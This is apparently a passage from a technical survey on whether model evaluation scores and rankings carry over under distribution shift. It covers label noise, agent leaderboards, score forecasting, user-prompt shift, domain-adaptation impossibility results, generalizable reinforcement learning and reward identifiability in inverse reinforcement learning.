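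Miller and colleagues found such scatter in some cases, including tissue slides from a new hospital and some forms of artificial image noise. Some models trained on larger and more varied data also fell off the line. The line is therefore a pattern seen in particular shifts and groups of models, and an evaluator has to check it again for each new shift.

### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Fitting the line requires correct labels for the shifted data, which evaluators often lack. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed instead measuring how often two neural networks give the same answer, which needs no labels. Wherever accuracy on the shifted data followed a line against accuracy on the original data, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

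An evaluator can therefore fit the line to agreement between pairs of models and apply it to accuracy. In the example above, if agreement gave a = 0.95 and b = −0.37, the evaluator would predict 66% accuracy for the new model without labelling any shifted images. If agreement does not follow a line, accuracy may not follow one either.

The method depends on the two lines matching, because unlabelled data alone provably cannot determine a model's accuracy on a new distribution. Baek and colleagues observed the match only for neural networks. Networks that have learned the same shortcut can also agree on the same wrong answers.

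### How wrong labels can reverse the line

Sometimes the models that do best on the original distribution do worst on the shifted one. One cause, according to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), is label noise combined with nuisance features. Label noise means that some training examples carry the wrong label, and nuisance features are parts of the input that have no bearing on the correct answer.

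Their theorem concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. A few signal features determine the correct label. If training forces the classifier to fit every label, including the wrong ones, it also has to put weight on nuisance features that happen to distinguish the mislabelled examples. On new data from the same distribution, the contributions of these nuisance features mostly cancel out, so accuracy stays high. If a shift moves many of them in the direction opposite to the signs of their weights, their contributions add up and can outweigh the signal.

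Let m be the number of nuisance features with a nonzero weight. The shift adds an independent random amount to each of them, with mean νᵢ and a spread governed by σ, and leaves the signal features alone. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each of the m weights wᵢ has a size between τ and M.
- The shift pushes against the weights, so that −Σwᵢνᵢ / Σ|wᵢ| is at least some positive number γ.
- No positive sum is larger than τγm.

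The first two conditions mean that the shift lowers the sum by at least τγm on average. The third means that this is enough to cancel any positive sum. If C is the largest positive sum, the probability that the shift turns a given "yes" into a "no" is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

For example, with m = 100 nuisance features, τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.25 and C = 1.5, the average push is at least 2.5, Γ is 2, and at least 86% of correct "yes" answers flip. Raising only m to 200 increases Γ to 12.25, and more than 99.99% flip. The same push moves correct "no" answers further from the boundary, so a shift in one direction harms only one of the two classes.

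Sanyal and colleagues ran a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on the original distribution and fell on the shifted one. A larger training set contains more wrong labels, and the model fit them by putting weight on more nuisance features. When all the labels were correct, more data improved accuracy on both distributions.

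However, the simulated shift was unusually adverse, because the researchers built a separate one for each trained model, moving each nuisance feature against the sign of that model's weight. When they varied the shift's direction, the reversal appeared within 45° of the worst case, and the relationship became positive towards 90°. With 299 features, a random direction is usually within about 7° of a right angle to the worst case, so a shift unrelated to the model would rarely cause the reversal in this way.

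Experiments with images avoid that problem, since the shift was the same for every model. In one, networks of different widths learned whether a handwritten digit was below five. The digit's colour was a misleading clue, and its link to the label changed in the test. The two accuracies rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. In another experiment, more than 400 models learned to classify satellite images. In the training data, 90% of the images followed a fixed pairing of region and category, and label noise was assigned with probability 0.5. The test used later images. Among models that fitted every noisy label, the two accuracies again moved in opposite directions. This did not happen among models trained on clean labels, or among those that stopped short of fitting every noisy label, although in the latter group the two accuracies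 were less closely related.

The reversal thus needed heavy label noise, a misleading clue and an exact fit to the training data. Developers can check directly for an exact fit. If a model has perfect training accuracy on labels known to contain errors, that is a reason to distrust a ranking based on the original distribution.

### Public and hidden rankings of AI agents

Competitions with both a public and a hidden test allow a similar comparison for language-model agents, which plan and use software tools to complete tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports results from a 2025 competition in which 149 teams worked on maintaining industrial equipment. On the planning track, the rank correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 for 20 teams. On the execution track, it was −0.13 for 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to show whether the public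 ranking predicted the hidden one.

Average planning scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden test than on the public one. If teams used their public scores to choose what to submit, that may explain some of the drop. The hidden tasks may also have been harder. The public test separated the teams poorly, since the 20 planning teams had only eight distinct scores.

Rank correlations also depend on how much the systems differ. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between the tests is 10² / (10² + 3²), or 0.92, but if that standard deviation is only 2 points, the correlation falls to 2² / (2² + 3²), or 0.31. The ImageNet comparison included models that scored below 60% and others above 80%, so it was likely to produce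 a stable order. Buyers usually choose among a few leading systems with similar scores, whose order is much less stable.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes judging agent rankings by predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks on one set of tasks and their ranks on new ones, such as held-out scenarios, different kinds of equipment or reworded requests. The paper also sketches a score for individual agents, which is an agent's average result minus penalties for unstable ranks and uneven performance. It leaves the size of the penalties to a future study, so nobody yet knows whether this score would predict better than a plain average.

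### How quickly do scores go out of date?

A benchmark score often averages results on questions from many years. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested how well such averages predict scores on later questions. They used 12 datasets of dated material, such as news articles, patents, legal decisions and scientific papers. They ran 13 openly available models, six of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They forecast each configuration's score for a given year or month from its scores on earlier material.

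The table shows the average error of three forecasting methods, in percentage points. Chronos-2 is a general-purpose model for forecasting time series. LiveCodeBench is a separate collection of programming problems, with published results for 28 models.

| Forecast | Next year, 12 datasets | Next month, 10 datasets | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
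| Most recent score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Scores lost predictive value gradually. In the monthly data, the 90th-percentile forecast error grew by 2.5 points as the age of the score rose from one month to 48. On LiveCodeBench, with related models merged into families, the average error grew from 8.2 points with a one-month-old score to 18.7 with a twelve-month-old one. Models may have seen some of the older programming problems in training, which would inflate their scores. But the most recent score still beat the long-run average by 39% using only problems released after each model's training data ended.

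No standard discount to scores on older material would work, because scores on newer material can be either lower or higher. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on newer material when matching citations to scientific papers, but better on it when answering questions about the news.

A more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better choice of model. Suppose models A and B will score 70 and 68. A forecast of 80 and 78 is off by 10 points for both but correctly ranks A first, while a forecast of 69 and 70 is within 2 points for both but ranks B first. Thomas and colleagues found this problem in the monthly data. Forecasting with the most recent score cut the average error by 19.8% compared with using the long-run average, but only by 3.3% after they removed the error common to all models, and it led to worse choices of model. Chronos-2 kept a 23.3% advantage after the same correction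 and led to better choices.

For yearly forecasts, recent scores and Chronos-2 both roughly halved how often the chosen model fell more than 2 points short of the best one. Averaging failed most clearly on a dataset in which models assign scientific papers to subject categories. The long-run average picked Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 target years because of its lead on the oldest papers, but Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was the best model in 10 of them.

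These forecasts go from earlier questions to later ones, using the same fixed models. Many of the "future" questions were older than the models. The study is good evidence that recent material is a better guide to slightly newer material than older material is, but a full test of forecasting would compare predictions with real traffic after release.

### Shifts in what users ask

The prompts that language models receive also vary with who uses them. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied about 479,000 English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The study grouped the prompts by time, region and user group, based on when people started using the service and how heavily they used it. It measured similarity with MAUVE, an index that is near 1 for matching collections of text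 and near 0 for very different ones. Randomly chosen collections of prompts scored 0.96.

The researchers then trained copies of three small models on prompts from one source and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each with a copy trained on prompts from the same source as the test, and GPT-4o judged which gave the better answer. The table shows how often the model trained on the other source lost or won. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

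| Test prompts came from | Similarity to training prompts | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| A different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| A different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The overall loss rate was 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a large drop in performance. The loss rate is the share of comparisons lost, not the size of the drop in accuracy, so a model could lose most comparisons by small margins.

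Model rankings reversed almost completely across user groups and regions. Each group supplied both training and test prompts. A model trained on group A's prompts usually beat one trained on group B's when both were tested on group A's prompts, and usually lost when they were tested on group B's. An evaluator who tested both models on only one group's prompts would therefore usually have picked the wrong model for the other group.

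The similarity index did not predict these losses well. User groups were slightly more alike than time periods, but losses were twice as frequent between user groups. This is partly because both models in the comparison over time trained on samples from the earlier months, so their training data overlapped. Repetition may also have contributed, because some heavy users sent many variations of one template. A model trained on that group's prompts could have practised on near-copies of the test prompts, even though the researchers removed exact duplicates.

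### From school arithmetic to competition mathematics

Researchers can train a model on one benchmark and check whether its scores on others move in the same direction. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, then tested them on eight other mathematics benchmarks without further training. The training method, GRPO, has a model write a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved on a single try, averaged over two training runs with groups of 16 answers.

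| Benchmark | DeepSeek-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | +5.2 | +3.0 | +11.2 |
| MetaMathQA | +6.1 | +4.2 | +6.0 |
| OpenMath2 | +2.4 | +7.7 | +3.6 |
| MATH-500 | +1.1 | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| NuminaMath | −1.0 | +3.5 | +2.8 |
| IMO-Bench | +0.2 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| AIME-2026 | 0.0 | +4.8 | 0.0 |
| HMMT-2025 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Scores rose in 19 of the 24 cases, fell in two and stayed at zero in three. The direction of change mostly carried over, but its size did not. On the AIME and HMMT competition problems, the two models without specialised reasoning training stayed at or near zero. The third model, which had been trained on a larger model's reasoning, improved on AIME from 1.3% to 6.2%.

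Some of the largest gains were on benchmarks closely related to GSM8K. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, and MetaMathQA includes rewritten ones. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since AIME and HMMT have only 30 problems each and the NuminaMath test has 99.

Which model scored higher depended on the benchmark. After training with groups of four answers, DeepSeek-7B solved 40.3% of GSM-Plus and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 34.8%. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-7B solved 15.5% and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 73.2%. The better group size for DeepSeek-7B also differed between benchmarks. It was four on GSM-Plus and 16 on MetaMathQA.

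### One correct answer or consistently correct answers

A score can also mislead when the questions stay the same, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Ghosh and colleagues tested a DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B model after training it with groups of 16 answers. It solved 86.9% of the MetaMathQA problems on a single try, but 96.5% at least once in five tries, so it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on at least about a tenth of the problems.

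Two models that both score 97% on a single try can differ widely in consistency. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and always answered the rest correctly, it would also get 97% of questions right five times in a row. If it instead had an independent 3% chance of failing on every try, it would get a question right five times in a row only 86% of the time. Its failures would then be spread over many more questions than a single run would show, and a user who repeated a test question could get a wrong answer even though the model had passed it before.

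## What can a score guarantee when the shift is unknown?

Rankings and trends often carry over from one test to another, but researchers know this only for shifts where they later obtained the correct answers. Before deployment, developers usually have a labelled test set and perhaps a batch of unlabelled inputs from the deployment setting. Without further assumptions, no amount of this data can guarantee anything about accuracy in deployment.

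### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a hospital tests a program that classifies chest scans as healthy or diseased, and it is right on 90% of a very large test set. A clinic that wants to use the program supplies 1,000 scans without diagnoses. Of these, 600 resemble the test scans, and the program is right on 540 of them. The other 400 come from a new scanner that leaves a faint mark that appears in none of the test scans, and the program calls all 400 healthy.

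Two different worlds would produce exactly these data:

| | Marked scans are all healthy | Marked scans are all diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hospital's test | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the 600 ordinary scans | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the 400 marked scans | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy at the clinic | 94% | 54% |

The evaluator sees the same test results, clinic scans and answers from the program in both worlds. Any method that predicts accuracy from these data must give the same prediction in both. Since the true accuracies are 40 points apart, the prediction must be wrong by at least 20 points in one of them. Adding any number of unlabelled scans would not help, because they would also look the same in both worlds.

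Rankings are no more guaranteed to carry over than scores. A rival program could give the same answers on ordinary scans but call every marked scan diseased. The two programs would tie on the hospital's test, and either one could be 40 points better at the clinic.

A diagnosis for a single marked scan would show which of these two cases is real. In practice, the marked scans could be a mixture of healthy and diseased, so the evaluator would need diagnoses for a random sample of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 diagnoses are enough to estimate the diseased share of marked scans to within 10 points at 95% confidence. If accuracy on the ordinary scans is still 90%, this gives an estimate of accuracy on all the clinic's scans to within 4 points. If the clinic defined the disease differently, accuracy on the ordinary scans could change too, and overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to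 100%.

### When do the data determine accuracy?

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They consider an evaluator who knows the full evaluation distribution, including labels, and how often each input occurs in deployment. A classifier's deployment accuracy is identifiable if only one value is consistent with this knowledge and the evaluator's assumptions about the shift. They proved that the evaluator can identify the accuracy of every possible classifier if and only if the same knowledge and assumptions determine the probability of each label for each deployment input.

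If the information does fix those probabilities, the evaluator can calculate any classifier's accuracy by averaging. To see why the condition is also necessary, suppose that two sets of probabilities both fit. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probability that input x has the label 1 under each. Now take a classifier that answers 0 wherever p(x) is larger and 1 wherever q(x) is larger. It makes more errors if p is true than if q is true, and the difference between its two error rates is

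average of |p(x) − q(x)| over deployment inputs

This is above zero whenever p and q differ on inputs that occur in deployment, so the evaluator cannot tell how accurate the classifier is. Anyone who knew the label probabilities could build the best possible classifier by choosing the more probable label for each input. Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best classifier.

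The theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, but a particular classifier can be easier to score. For example, if a clinic knows that 10% of its patients have a disease, it can conclude that a program that calls everyone healthy is 90% accurate on them, without knowing which patients are ill.

So no single method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. For example, a method that is correct for covariate shift can be wrong for label shift, in which each label becomes more or less common but the inputs with that label look the same as before. Suppose a program diagnoses an illness in everyone who coughs. In the test, half the patients are ill, and 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones cough. At a new clinic, 36% of patients cough, down from 60% in the test.

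| | Test | Clinic, if covariate shift | Clinic, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Coughing patients who are ill | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| All patients who are ill | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the program | 80% | 83% | 72% |

If a cough is still as strong a sign of the illness as it was in the test, accuracy rises to 83%. If the illness has become rarer, coughs are more often false alarms and accuracy falls to 72%. In both cases 36% of the clinic's patients cough, so the clinic can't tell from its unlabelled data which case it is in.

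Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and state that the two error rates differ for every classifier. This claim is too strong and results from a sign error in their derivation. The error rates are equal if both labels are equally common in the test and the classifier's cut-off lies midway between the curves. The impossibility result still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the error rates differ.

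### A bound on deployment error

Research on domain adaptation, which means training a system on one distribution for use on another, has tried to work out what else an evaluator needs to know. The classic answer is a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the set of classifiers that a training method can choose from, each of which answers 0 or 1. Then every classifier h in H satisfies

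deployment error of h ≤ evaluation error of h + ½d + λ

The distance d measures how much the share of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree can change between evaluation and deployment. It is twice the largest such change over all pairs in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of evaluation error and deployment error that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

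- In deployment, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus how often the two disagree.
- They disagree in deployment at most ½d more often than they do on evaluation inputs.
- On evaluation inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their errors.

Adding these up gives the evaluation error of h, plus ½d, plus both errors of h*, which together are λ.

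Measuring the evaluation error requires labelled data, but the distance can be estimated from unlabelled inputs by training another classifier to tell evaluation inputs from deployment inputs. If the best such classifier mistakes 30% of evaluation inputs for deployment inputs and 40% of deployment inputs for evaluation inputs, ½d is 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3. Strictly, this classifier must come from a family whose members each separate the inputs on which two members of H disagree from those on which they agree. Finding the best one usually takes too much computation, so researchers approximate it. A poor approximation underestimates the distance, which makes the calculated bound too low.

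The remaining term, λ, depends on deployment labels, so measuring it usually takes at least some labelled deployment data, as Redko and colleagues point out. With an evaluation error of 0.10, a ½d of 0.30 and a λ of 0.04, the bound limits deployment error to 0.44, but it gives no guarantee if λ is unknown.

Estimating the distance from samples adds another term to the bound. For m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, it is

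4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers with nine features, v is 10, and keeping the extra term to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 445,000 inputs from each distribution. Neural networks are far more flexible than these classifiers.

A more flexible H may contain a classifier that works well in both places, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs of classifiers that disagree, which can raise d. In the scan example, two classifiers that differ only on marked scans agree on every scan in the hospital's test but disagree on 40% of the clinic's scans. If H contains such a pair, ½d is at least 0.4 and the bound is at least 0.50. A bound that high covers even the case where the marked scans are diseased and the program's error is 0.46.

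### Plausible assumptions that are not enough

By this bound, a classifier trained on evaluation data will do well in deployment if the distance and λ are both small. λ is hard to measure. Covariate shift is the assumption that the right label for each input stays the same, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that it can't replace the requirement of a small λ.

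| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee low deployment error? |
|---|---|
| Small distance and small λ | Yes |
| Covariate shift and small distance | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |

For both failing pairs, the theorems apply to every learning method that has no deployment labels and to samples of any size. For each method and sample size, there is a case that satisfies both assumptions but in which, at least half the time, the method's classifier has a deployment error of 50% or more.

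Covariate shift and a small distance are not enough to guarantee that a score transfers, as a simple example shows. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The evaluation uses only odd numbers, all labelled 0, and deployment uses only even numbers. H contains threshold classifiers, which answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Any two of these disagree only on the numbers between their cut-offs. The counts of odd and even numbers in that range differ by at most one, so ½d is only 1/50, or 0.02.

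The even numbers could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. In either case, one fixed rule labels all 100 numbers, so covariate shift holds. The learner sees the same data in both cases. Its classifier gets each even number right in one case and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. λ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the learner can't measure it.

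Covariate shift is a weak assumption here because no input occurs in both distributions. A little overlap would not help much. If one in a million evaluation inputs were an even number, the distributions would overlap, but a test of 1,000 examples would have only about a 0.1% chance of including an even number. Tests of language models have a similar problem because few long prompts occur twice in exactly the same form.

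The failure of covariate shift with a small λ also casts doubt on reweighting. Suppose test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. The best threshold classifier cuts off at 0.7 and is right 90% of the time. In deployment, all inputs lie above 0.9. An evaluator who reweights the test to match deployment will count only the test inputs above 0.9, all of which the classifier gets wrong, and will predict an accuracy of 0%.

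That prediction is correct if the labels have stayed the same. But if the deployment inputs now have the label 0, true accuracy is 100%, and the original score of 90% was much closer. To make this a proof about covariate shift, Ben-David and colleagues interleave evaluation and deployment inputs in the top tenth of the range, as with the odd and even numbers, so that no input changes its label.

Unlabelled deployment inputs are still valuable. Redko and colleagues describe a theorem about three points on a line, the outer two labelled 1 and the middle one labelled 0. No linear classifier gets all three right. Suppose the evaluation contains all three equally often, while deployment contains the middle point and only one of the outer points. Without information about which outer point occurs in deployment, a learner may choose a classifier that is wrong half the time there, even with every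 label available. A few unlabelled deployment inputs would show which outer point occurs, and a linear classifier can get that point and the middle one right.

More optimistic assumptions don't remove the cost of such data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assumed that the distributions were very closely related and that a small, known class contained a perfect classifier for deployment. They proved that the total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper to collect.

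### Similar environments with a hidden shared solution

Agents that act over many steps face a further difficulty, because small differences between environments can add up. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, studied families of environments with the same states, the same actions and runs of H steps (H is now a number, no longer a set of classifiers). Returns lie between 0 and 1. The number ξᵣ is the largest difference in reward between any two environments for the same action in the same state. Similarly, ξₜ is the largest difference in the probability of ending up in any given set of next states. For any policy π and any two environments M₁ and M₂ in the family,

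|V(π; M₁) − V(π; M₂)| ≤ H(ξᵣ + ξₜ)

In a run of 200 steps, if ξᵣ and ξₜ are both 0.0001, a policy's return can change by at most 0.04. If they are both 0.01, the limit is 4, which is useless because returns cannot differ by more than 1.

Malik and colleagues proved that a shared solution does not always make up for larger differences between environments. A family has Weak Proximity if its environments are similar in this sense and one policy, starting from the initial state, earns within α of the best possible return in all of them. For such a family, the number of queries an agent needs to come within 0.25 of the best average return grows exponentially with H in the worst case, where a query means trying one action in one state. This holds even if α is 0, the transition dynamics are identical, rewards differ only by an amount proportional to 1/H, and each environment is easy to solve on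 its own.

In the proof, the shared solution is hidden in a tree where the agent turns left or right at every step. Halfway through the run, the agent enters one of 2^(H/2 − 1) branches. One branch contains a path that gives a total reward of 1 in every environment. Each of the other branches also contains a path with a total reward of 1, but the position of that path changes from one environment to the next. The reward comes in small equal amounts towards the end of the path.

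An agent can easily solve a single environment by entering any branch, searching for the first reward and following the rewards to the end. But the path it finds this way almost certainly moves between environments. With 200 steps, its policy earns the full return of 1 in the training environment and averages no more than 0.01 across the family. To find the path that never moves, the agent has to enter the right branch, and nothing on the way there distinguishes that branch from about 6 × 10²⁹ others.

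The same thing can happen when rewards are identical and only the dynamics differ. In a second construction, an agent on the wrong path has a 10/H chance of falling off at each step in the second half of a run of H steps. When H is 200, that is a 5% chance at each of about 100 steps, so the agent reaches the reward 0.6% of the time.

Strong Proximity is stricter and requires the shared policy's return to be within α of the best return from every state, including states the policy would never reach. The tree fails this condition because, once an agent is in an ordinary branch, the best path depends on the environment.

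Under Strong Proximity, Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that learns efficiently. At each step, it samples many environments, tries every action and estimates the best return still available afterwards. It then picks the action with the highest average. In the tree, this method would fail at the first turn, because both directions can still lead to a return of 1 in every environment. Under Strong Proximity, the shared policy's action is close to the best in every environment, so a high average is a reliable guide. For A actions, a tolerance of ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of environments to sample at each step is

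n = (H²/ε²) ln(2HA/δ)

For 200 steps, two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 39 million. This number grows roughly with the square of H, not exponentially. The average return can fall short of the best by ε + 3αH, plus a similar term for errors in the estimated returns. Rewards can differ between environments by any amount, but the dynamics must be deterministic and identical. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting, several steps removed from practice.

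These results are about finding a good policy, which is much harder than scoring one. An evaluator given the policy for the hidden path could confirm that it works by running it in a random sample of environments. The risk is to developers who train and test in one environment and expect the score to carry over to others because they look similar.

### Are real shifts this bad?

Practitioners can reply that shifts in practice are rarely designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, and that trained networks are not arbitrary functions. The regularities found across image tests support this reply, and so do experiments by Garg and colleagues. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, sets a threshold on a classifier's confidence so that the share of test answers above it equals the classifier's test accuracy. It then predicts that accuracy in deployment will equal the share of deployment answers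 above the same threshold. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across artificial image corruptions, rebuilt datasets, unfamiliar subgroups and shifts from real applications.

The method is still subject to the two-worlds problem, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. If the scan program's confidence were above the threshold on all 400 marked scans and on 540 of the ordinary ones, the method would predict 94% accuracy in both worlds. That prediction would be exactly right if the marked scans were healthy and 40 points too high if they were diseased.

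To show that such failures are rare, evaluators need to test on a sample of shifts. Each shift counts as one observation, no matter how many images it contains. Twenty independent shifts without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Multiple corrupted versions of one image collection are not independent shifts. Evaluators also need to choose the method and define a serious failure before they see the labels. The sampled shifts should arise in the same way as the one the system will face. Garg and colleagues found that methods that learn from earlier labelled shifts can fail on a real-world shift when they have no labelled examples of similar shifts.

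The argument that trained models are special holds only if they have a specific property that survives the shift. One candidate is calibration. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. If a model stayed calibrated in deployment, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, so its accuracy could be measured without labels. But Garg and colleagues cite evidence that networks calibrated on one distribution are generally not calibrated on a new one.

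Evidence from natural shifts is much less reassuring when someone is looking for failures. Suppose a filter fails on 0.1% of test inputs. An attacker who tries 5,000 independent inputs has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that gets through, and can then send it repeatedly. The filter's accuracy on that traffic is zero, even though every input could have appeared in the test. A limit on how much more common an input can become would restrict the damage, but attackers who choose their own inputs face no such limit. They can also target inputs that are likely to fail. Someone who knew a model's weights, for example, could produce the kind of worst-case shift that Sanyal and colleagues simulated.

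An agent can also select for its own prediction errors when it compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. The chosen plan's predicted reward is likely to be too high, just as the score is when developers keep the best of many tested policies. If the agent's prediction is far too high for one plan in 1,000, a search through 2,000 independent plans has an 86% chance of including at least one such plan. People's reactions can have a similar effect, as when loan applicants learn what a scoring model rewards and change their applications to suit it. In these cases, evaluators need tests in which someone searches for failures at least as hard as the attacker, the agent or the applicants will.

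## Does a reward function learned in one environment stay correct in another?

A learned reward function can fit all the data from one environment and still rank policies wrongly in another. Searching for failures requires a reward function that identifies them. For many tasks nobody can write that function down, so developers learn it from data, such as a skilled driver's steering or people's choices between two chatbot answers, and then use it to train or score systems in other settings.

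### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that explains a demonstrator's behaviour, given an assumed relationship between reward and behaviour. Its users hope that the reward function will still be correct in environments where copying the behaviour would fail. One driver's exact steering is of little use for a different car in a different city, but a reward for arriving quickly and safely could be used to train a new policy there.

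Behaviour alone never determines a unique reward function. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour if the algorithm assumes the demonstrator is optimal. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which rewards fit three standard models of a demonstrator: one who always takes a best action, one who takes better actions more often but sometimes errs, and one who maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Two kinds of change to a reward don't affect the behaviour of any of the three.

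Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later in a run. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the state's potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γ times a state's potential Φ when it enters that state. One step later it loses the full potential, but discounting shrinks that loss by the same factor γ, so the gain and loss cancel. Over a whole run, only −Φ of the starting state is left. Every policy's return from that starting state changes by this same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

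Redistribution moves reward among the states that an action can lead to, while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal chance. The average reward is 1 if both states give a reward of 1, and it is still 1 if X gives 1 + M and Y gives 1 − M, for any M. A demonstrator who cares about expected return will treat the two reward functions identically.

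Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. With unlimited data from either of the two imperfect demonstrators, an IRL algorithm recovers the correct ranking of all policies in the demonstrator's environment. Data from a perfect demonstrator shows which actions are best but usually not how the other actions compare.

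These results assume that the algorithm has the right model of the demonstrator, and people rarely fit such models. For example, many studies find that people don't discount delayed rewards by the γᵗ rule. An algorithm that assumes the error-prone demonstrator is sure to get the full ranking right only if the real demonstrator is of that type, though the error rate may differ. To find just the best policy, it is enough that the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

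### How a small change in dynamics can reverse a preference

The freedom to redistribute reward is harmless only while the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the agent in the example can take either the gamble between X and Y or a sure reward of 0.5, and that the true reward is 1 for both X and Y. In a new environment, the chance of reaching X falls from 50% to 49%. The mean of the second reward becomes

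0.49(1 + M) + 0.51(1 − M) = 1 − 0.02M

| Learned reward for X and Y | Mean at 50% | Mean at 49% | Preferred option at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | Gamble |
| 11 and −9 (M = 10) | 1 | 0.8 | Gamble |
| 51 and −49 (M = 50) | 1 | 0 | Sure 0.5 |
| −49 and 51 (M = −50) | 1 | 2 | Gamble |

If M is above 25, the learned reward wrongly ranks the sure 0.5 higher. Demonstrations at 50% can't rule this out, because the predicted behaviour there is the same in every row of the table.

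Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC ("standardised reward comparison") to measure how much two rewards disagree. The calculation first removes any difference that comes from shaping or redistribution under the given dynamics. It then treats each reward as a list of numbers, rescales it to length 1, and takes half the ordinary distance between the two lists. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

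For example, suppose an agent faces the same choice among options A, B and C at every step. One reward function gives them 10, 5 and 0, and another gives them 2, 0 and 1. Here, the first step amounts to subtracting each reward function's average, which leaves (5, 0, −5) and (1, −1, 0). Rescaling gives about (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). These are 1 apart, and the STARC distance is half that, or 0.5. A has the highest reward under both functions, but the order of B and C is reversed.

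That disagreement matters when a system doesn't follow the best policy. An agent that picks A and B equally often earns 7.5 per step under the first reward and 1 under the second. Switching permanently to C lowers the first reward to 0 but keeps the second at 1, so someone who had only the second reward would see no harm in the switch.

The distance limits how bad such a switch can be. If R₂ scores the new policy at least as high as the old one, then

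loss under R₁ ≤ U × (highest return − lowest return under R₁) × distance(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant that depends on the environment. There is a matching lower limit for the worst switch, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

Skalse and Abate's transfer theorems apply this distance to a reward learned under one set of dynamics and used under another. If the dynamics differ in even a single state, the demonstrations can't guarantee that the learned reward's best policy is the right one in the new environment. Whatever the demonstrator did, two rewards can both fit that behavior and still have a distance arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1 under the new dynamics.

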